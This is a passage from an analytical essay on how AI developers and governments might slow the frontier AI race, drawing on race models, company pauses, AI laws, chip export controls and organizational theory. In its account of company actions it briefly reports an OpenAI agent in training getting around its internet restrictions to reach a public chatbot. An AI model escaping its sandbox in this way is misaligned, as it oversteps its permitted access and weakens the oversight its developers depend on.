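The middle row represents rivals that learn from the leader by reading its papers, copying its products or hiring its staff. If a share d of their speed depends on the leader's advances, they close a lead of L months in L/(1 − d) months. Here L is 2 and d is 0.25, so they take about 2.7 months. For the frontier to stay still for all six months, d would have to be at least two thirds.

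The example measures capability in months of ordinary progress. It assumes that rivals otherwise move at a constant speed, that they return to full speed once they catch up, and that the leader makes no progress while stopped. The last assumption matters most in practice. A leader that postpones a training run but continues its research will restart with better methods and lose less ground, though it will also delay the frontier less.

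The leader may also become less careful once it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to unsafe development in an experiment with human participants. A careful company that pauses alone could therefore face more pressure to cut corners when it resumes.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers how careful teams are rather than how long they take. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

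A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also makes the team's AI riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where the team would have built the AI anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), as long as that is below 1. Safety s therefore falls as the number of teams n or the enmity e between them rises.

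The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If one of the five teams that know nothing withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though the others carry on. But withdrawing can raise the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability counts for a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

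More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to take risks. But their teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so the model can't represent a leader that slows down to see whether others will follow.

### When a rival would slow down too

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible AI development. Once the better of the two companies' AI systems is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

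The outcome depends on the danger, meaning the rate at which disasters would arrive if both companies raced, averaged in a way that reflects its effect on profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown in the model's main type of equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never slows down.

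Between the two values, both racing and pacing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example with a danger of 0.9, a company slightly in the lead slows to the speed of safety research and its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe and earn more than they would by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed, so a leader that expects this won't slow down.

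The same slowdown can therefore start a lasting truce or give away a lead, depending on what the rival intends. Openness also has the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model. When companies can hide their progress until they release a model, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the period of secrecy is short. Frontier developers constantly adjust their plans, so the newer model probably describes them better on this point.

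It still leaves out a good deal. It has only two companies, and both know how great the danger is. In the actual industry, chief executives disagree about whether the danger calls for a joint slowdown.

### The call to slow down

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense because studying existing models would reveal little about dangerous ones. By September 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research.

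Amodei's September essay did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The only step the company took alone was to admit embedded evaluators, who can verify a slowdown but don't cause one. Amodei left it to companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress together, and noted that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects the other chief executives' replies. Altman agreed that AI should develop more slowly "than it otherwise could", though still rapidly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had suggested that summer that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model, which they would have every incentive to do thoroughly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing"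 but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its own models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold, said market forces were enough. Zuckerberg's objection matters more for the race because Meta has the money and computing power to continue while others wait.

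### What the companies did

OpenAI was the first to pause. In late September, it stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) calls it the second halt in three months and dates the earlier one to July, after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Heath dates a pause to August. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

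OpenAI's pause came about two weeks after Altman had endorsed pacing, but the company's own incidents explain it better than Amodei's essay does. Anthropic didn't immediately follow with a pause of its own, and announced a delay only two months later. In between, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was speeding up even though its chief executive had called for a slowdown, much as one would expect of a developer unwilling to slow down alone.

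On November 30 Anthropic acted alone and postponed pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Ortutay reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. According to Rojas, the employees Anthropic moved to safety projects came from the teams that push the frontier forward, so their absence may also slow the company.

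Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. Lotz reported that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, with no human involved.

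### OpenAI's answer

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals later the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

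OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means predicting the next word is about as hard as guessing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI has published its own scores, which makes hidden progress somewhat more visible. But perplexity may miss much of what matters, since later training can make a model far better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting text.

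Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues for shared rules because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind, and says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither Constantin nor Lotz reported a new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

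By early December, Anthropic's main rival had responded to the delay with a sympathetic proposal but had made no known sacrifice. Five days is too short a time to judge that response, though, and a company could slow down without announcing it. A clearer test will come in January if Anthropic extends the delay and OpenAI has a training run ready to start.

### Critics who want more

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model to estimate what the new measures would achieve:

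| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two milestones |

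These estimates are highly uncertain, and Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a little too low, but the ranking makes sense. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. But the waiting period recurs with every new model and affects the research. If Anthropic trained six such models in a year, its researchers would spend 84 days using an older model instead of their best one.

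A delay to Anthropic's milestones delays the rest of the world only if no competitor reaches them first. In the worked example, even a developer with a long enough lead would have to stop all its progress to keep the frontier from advancing for six weeks, and Anthropic has not done that.

Lifland supports the waiting period but would go much further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, which can't be determined from experience so far.

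### Critics who see self-interest

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and predicts that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause, which gives that prediction some support. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from new competitors.

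Karpf was writing in September, before Anthropic had postponed anything. The November delay is some evidence against him, because a company that cared only about its advantage would have started training on time. The evidence isn't strong, though, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it had raised its money on the stock market, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price can reflect other news, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

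### A lead long enough to stop alone

The main exception to Emery and Trist's claim about turbulent fields would be a developer so far ahead that it doesn't need to bargain. With a 12-month lead, the developer in the worked example could stop for six months, during which the frontier would not advance, and restart with a six-month lead. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar result when everyone's capabilities are public. The top team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes every precaution once Δ reaches e.

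OpenAI may once have had such a lead. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. No rival passed it in that time, and competitors took about another year to release a model that was clearly as good, so OpenAI could delay at least that one model without falling behind. While it was holding GPT-4 back, however, it released ChatGPT, which was built on a weaker model and set off the rush that reduced its lead.

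No developer has a lead like that in December 2026. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the frontier stands still for three months, or four if a quarter of its rivals' speed depends on the leader. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Even if every American developer stopped, the frontier would stand still for a year at most, because Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American advances.

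A developer with a large enough lead would also have to be willing to give it up. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines that Anthropic is two months ahead when its evidence that its models are safe collapses, triggering its conditional promise to delay. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, or about $120 billion over the two months. It probably tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training.

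A lead could grow quickly if AI takes over more of AI research. A company that is three months ahead and doubles its speed makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six, so its lead in capability grows even if its lead in time doesn't. That could eventually give one developer a large enough lead to stop without consulting anyone. But it would have to use each new model to help build the next as soon as possible, which Anthropic's waiting period is meant to prevent.

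## What states can change, and what they cannot

A state can turn a safety norm into a legal duty for every developer under its jurisdiction, which no developer can do to its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg was free to reject a coordinated slowdown when Amodei proposed one, but Meta has to obey California law. Outside its jurisdiction, though, a state is one competitor among others. The United States could slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together and still have to compete with China, much as Anthropic now competes with OpenAI.

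The questions for companies therefore apply to states too: who makes the decision, whether the state's conduct changed it, and whether the change lasted once it became burdensome.

### Laws that require openness

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

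New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers starting in 2028.

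The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can follow these rules. Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
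|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

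A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, enough to concern its board. The American state laws probably work mostly through publicity, because critics, customers and plaintiffs can use a company's breach of its own published framework against it.

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how soon a developer may start on the next one. The European rules come closest. Signatories of the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and withdrawing a model from sale in Europe doesn't stop the developer from training its successor elsewhere.

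The computing thresholds are also going out of date. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore be exempt from California's requirements for frontier models.

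Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so states can still regulate AI for now. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws, which he calls transparency legislation suited to a time when the risks were vague. He now wants binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

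### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of this kind by December 4, 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The federal proposals differ in how much they would demand. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

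The SAFE AI Act matters most for the speed of the race, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, long after the period in which Amodei fears misaligned agents could take over the internet.

Anthropic has tried to influence these laws as well as obey them. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

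Six weeks later, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The company may have changed its position because of the criticism, or because its own view of the danger had changed. Lifland supports this power but expects officials and companies to argue over individual decisions, since nobody can yet measure these risks well.

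### Chips as a brake on China

Export controls are the best test of whether one state can change the speed of the race, because the United States has used them against China since October 2022, when it began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a license. BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so its rules can bind a manufacturer in Taiwan.

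The government has both loosened and tightened the controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review.

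Sellers must meet several conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, one is that the processing power they export to China may not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States. A seller that used this whole allowance would send China a third of the processing power it shipped to the two countries.

Chinese companies may also have bought better chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that some with operations in countries like Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licenses. BIS responded on May 31, 2026, with guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement dates from November 2023, so any such purchases probably broke a rule already in force.

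Until late 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia chips could still rent them in another country's data center. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

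The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated for each chip as its speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips with the same score, nearly three times the limit. Training a frontier model in 2026 would take far more chips.

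The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### What the controls achieve

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centers. That would be a large effect, but it depends on the controls working completely. Several ways round them remain:

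- The limit applies to a single data center or to a group linked by a network. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centers. This would suit it better for serving customers than for training, since chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly.
- Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.
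- An exporter has to know how the buyer will use the chips. A customer that hides its Chinese owner may get through.
- BIS can still license sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China itself.
- Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own chips, which American rules can hinder but not stop.

China can also retaliate. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of the companies on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By November both governments had agreed to suspend their measures. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes this as an exchange, with the American suspension due to last until November 9, 2026.

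The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks. The United States adopted it alone but could not keep it once China retaliated. This looks like the rivalry in Emery and Trist's disturbed-reactive environment, with governments in place of companies. The general controls on chips have lasted much longer, although the H200 decision shows that the United States can relax those too in pursuit of other aims.

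Even perfect controls would slow only the developers behind the frontier, not leaders such as OpenAI or Google. Controls can help slow the frontier only indirectly, by giving American developers a longer lead, which they could use for safety work or to get further ahead.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

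*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither defines what counts as an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents and share good methods of testing models before release. But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

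He may have become less reluctant since. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish minimum guardrails. The new rule on remote access took effect the same day, so the two governments were cooperating on safety while one tried to slow the other's developers.

The hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, but with it, one government could learn of a dangerous accident in the other country directly, instead of from rumors or spies, and would be less likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. It will be tested when one of them has an accident it would rather hide, perhaps because a report would reveal how advanced its models are.

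### Slowing down alone or by agreement

People who want a slower race disagree about how much the United States could achieve without China. Amodei proposes a slowdown among democratic countries, and he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He writes in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes this to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Amodei doesn't claim that, but he mentions China only briefly.

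Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want an international agreement because they expect safety research to take much longer than the American lead allows. If negotiations failed because China's leaders were determined to race, Lifland's group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let the American lead be 9 months, the middle of Amodei's range of 6 to 12. The table gives the total delay to the frontier before Chinese developers catch up, with all speeds measured against the normal American one:

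| Chinese speed | Delay if American developers stop | Delay if they go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 months | 9 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 18 months |
| Half | 18 months | No limit, with 6 months gained every year |

If Chinese developers move at full speed, an American slowdown can't gain more time than the American lead, however mild the slowdown is. If chip controls slow China, a partial American slowdown gains more time than a full stop, which is the best argument for acting at home first. With Chinese progress at three quarters of its normal speed, cutting American progress to half speed would gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The many years that Lifland wants would require controls about twice as effective, or China's consent.

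The calculation assumes constant speeds, and the delays would be longer if Chinese progress depended on American advances.

Past experience doesn't suggest that controls alone can do that much. Developers held to half speed since October 2022 would have lost about two years to the leaders by now, far more than the actual gap. The earlier controls had large loopholes, some of which the November rule closes, so their effects may understate what stricter controls could do. But a country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has more reason to make its own, which would weaken the controls over time.

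Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a government should limit. Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. This would matter even more in an agreement with China, because neither government would trust the other's judgment. A cap would be less useful if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same chips.

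Either side could cheat on an agreement with China, and a secret data center might give the cheater a decisive lead. The case for an agreement is that American restraint alone cannot extend the race by years if China wants to move fast. Countries have jointly restrained a dangerous industry before, in the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, but that agreement did not require two military rivals to give up an advantage over each other.

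### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Both plans rely on the American government to push its developers toward caution. But in its fiercest dispute with a leading developer in 2026, the government wanted restrictions removed. Anthropic had sold Claude to the Defense Department on the condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows a court's account of what happened next. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

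Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon's actions were unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

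On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different law. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

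The dispute remained unresolved in late November. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Lin's decision still stood. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had carried on without Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

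The Pentagon changed Anthropic's environment by taking away a large customer and making Claude harder for defense contractors to use. But it did not get what it had asked for, because Anthropic accepted these losses and kept its two restrictions. Resource dependence theory explains this fairly well. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and investors still backed its stock market debut in November. A developer that depended more on military contracts might have given in.

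The government was not united either. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the Anthropic blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. BIS issued the November chip rule but credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026). A developer therefore deals with several agencies, and may find an ally in one while it fights another.

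The same dispute shows a risk of letting the government control the pace of AI. An official who can block a model because it is dangerous might also block it because its maker has offended the administration. In his own proposal, Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and would limit the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three.

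## The collaborative institutions the theory calls for

In Emery and Trist's remedy for a turbulent field, members come to share values that matter more to them than their separate interests, and they form an organizational matrix, a non-hierarchical relationship among dissimilar organizations that hold those values. Emery and Trist did not expect governments to bring order to the field by themselves. They thought bodies outside state control were more likely to supply the authority that members would respect.

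### Shared values

An organization in a turbulent field can't predict where its actions will lead. Emery and Trist observed that people in every society have dealt with this problem by looking for rules, such as the Ten Commandments, that give them a "ready calculus". Someone who accepts a rule against lying doesn't have to work out the consequences of each lie. Similarly, a developer that accepts a rule against using an untested model to build its successor doesn't have to predict what that model would do.

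Ashby's reasoning about linked problems suggests how much effort a shared rule could save. An organization that must solve ten linked problems in the same attempt, with an even chance on each, needs about 1,000 attempts. If a rule that everyone follows settles seven of them, the organization needs about eight. Emery and Trist similarly expected a whole field to become simpler and relatively static once effective values emerged.

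But if the rule settles even one of the seven wrongly, no number of attempts at the other three will help. Emery and Trist called the change regressive when the values don't fit what the new environment requires. For example, a shared belief that the first company to build superintelligence wins everything would greatly simplify decisions at AI developers but probably make them much worse.

Values also spread slowly. Emery and Trist cited the psychologist Rensis Likert's estimate that new group values may take ten to fifteen years to spread through one large corporation or government department. They thought a whole society would need at least a generation, and wondered whether that was fast enough. Anthropic is about five years old, so an AI industry that had to develop its values from nothing would almost certainly develop them too late.

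Merrelyn Emery later corrected the theory, arguing that people need shared ideals rather than shared values. A value, such as fairness, guides how people behave, while an ideal, such as perfect health, is something they strive for but never fully reach. If people in conflict already share ideals, they can collaborate without first spending a generation instilling them.

The Emerys drew out these ideals through the search conference, a meeting of about 35 people that lasts two to five days. People first discuss changes in the world around them, then agree on a future they want and plan how to reach it. Babüroğlu (1992), in *Tracking the Development of the Emery-Trist Systems Paradigm (ETSP)*, explains that participants attend as themselves rather than as representatives of their employers, because individuals change faster than organizations do.

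This freedom has drawbacks. A researcher who speaks only for herself can't commit her company's computing power, and Fred Emery himself thought that people could pursue ideals only temporarily. An organization therefore has to preserve whatever the participants agree on in their three days together.

### The organizational matrix

The members of an organizational matrix first use their values to decide what belongs in the field, and therefore who does. Emery and Trist thought this selection would let members work out an arrangement without much formal hierarchy. Their model was the professional association. A medical association, for example, can limit membership to doctors who accept its code of conduct, but it doesn't run their practices.

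Refusing an applicant has little effect unless membership is worth having. A food company might join a hygiene scheme because supermarkets buy only from members. Likewise, a developer would lose nothing by staying outside a safety body unless customers, insurers, recruits or governments preferred members.

No member can dominate the others, because none can take over the others' roles. For instance, a chip designer can't replace an independent evaluator of AI models, even if the designer is a thousand times richer.

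Competition continues inside a matrix. Emery and Trist expected a successful matrix to make a turbulent field more like the clustered and disturbed-reactive types, in which strategy works again. But a company would have to choose goals that suited its own character and ways of reaching them that also served other parties' interests.

Emery and Trist warned that people used to rivalry would misunderstand such a body. Some would try to give it monolithic power, and others would resist. In a democracy, open resistance might stop the body before it started work. Elsewhere the resistance would be hidden, and the body might not keep its power for long. The farmers' union had met this kind of resistance from its own members.

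One of their examples was Britain's National Economic Development Council, which brought together ministers, employers and trade unions from 1962. They hoped it could help the economy escape its stop-and-go growth. It didn't, and the government abolished the council in 1992. Its members were dissimilar and shared an interest in growth, but they disagreed about wages, and the council had no power to bind them.

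### Organizing the middle

Trist spent much of his later career studying the level of organization between a single organization and the state. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, argued that Western industrial societies were "weak in the middle", which put too much strain on both governments and companies. He called a group of organizations that face the same problem a domain. An industry or a town can be a domain.

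The Norwegian shipping industry was one of his examples. Too few Norwegians wanted to go to sea, alcoholism was dangerously common even among officers, and poorly trained foreign crews couldn't handle sophisticated ships. No shipping company could solve these problems alone, so companies, several unions and maritime regulators discussed the design of new bulk carriers together. They chose the design that best suited a small community living at sea, with a common mess and recreation room for all ranks and a combined deck and engine crew.

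Trist mentions that Norwegian companies competed less with one another than with foreign fleets. They could therefore share a better ship design without losing much to each other. The AI industry lacks this favorable condition.

Another case began in Jamestown, New York, in 1972, after the largest local plant went bankrupt and unemployment rose above 10 percent. The mayor persuaded unions and managers, who had been fighting bitterly, to form a joint committee. Trist's team found that older workers' skills were disappearing, so the committee arranged courses with the local college and trained some of them to teach. By 1976 the committee's member plants had started more than 40 projects, and a large engine maker later came to the town.

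Many of the projects didn't last, but their ideas often reappeared in other plants. *Theme Appreciation as a Construct for Organizational Change*, which covers projects in ten Jamestown factories over four years, found that changes typically spread from part of one factory to part of another rather than throughout the factory where they began. Similarly, one AI company's safety team might adopt a test from another's while the managers who set release dates ignore it.

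Trist helped with the Jamestown program and had no similar town to compare it with, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery the committee caused. The case is better evidence that former opponents can keep cooperating for years, at least when the alternative is losing the town's jobs.

### Referent organizations

In 1983 Trist proposed that a domain needs a referent organization, a body that serves all its members without replacing any of them. Babüroğlu describes three functions:

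- It sets ground rules for members' present dealings and maintains the values they agreed on.
- It watches for new trends and problems, and helps members form a shared picture of the future they want.
- It provides infrastructure, such as an information service, that members can all use.

Members have to give up some of their sovereignty for the ground rules to be binding. For example, a developer might let a referent organization set the deadline for reporting accidents but keep control of its own products and prices.

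Babüroğlu recommends funding a referent organization from several sources, including public money, so that no one source gains unintended power over it. He also suggests that members take turns supplying its staff, which would keep a permanent bureaucracy from forming. Rotating staff would be risky in a technical field, because evaluating a frontier model takes rare skills and an engineer on loan from a developer may hesitate to criticize the company she will return to. Babüroğlu also wants the organization to have a distinctive competence of its own, which probably requires some permanent experts.

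According to Babüroğlu, Trist acknowledged that there was little experience of democratically ordered domains when he proposed the idea, and he considered developing them a major challenge.

### Strategy for a group

Two management scholars, Graham Astley and Charles Fombrun, treated cooperation as a kind of strategy in its own right. Fombrun and Astley (1983), in *Beyond Corporate Strategy*, argued that companies planned for each business and for the corporation as a whole but also needed to plan collectively. In a more theoretical article the same year, they classified groups of organizations by whether the members are similar and whether they deal with one another directly. The examples here are new:

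| Members | Direct dealings | Indirect dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Confederate: three large airlines that follow one another's fares | Agglomerate: thousands of farmers in one association |
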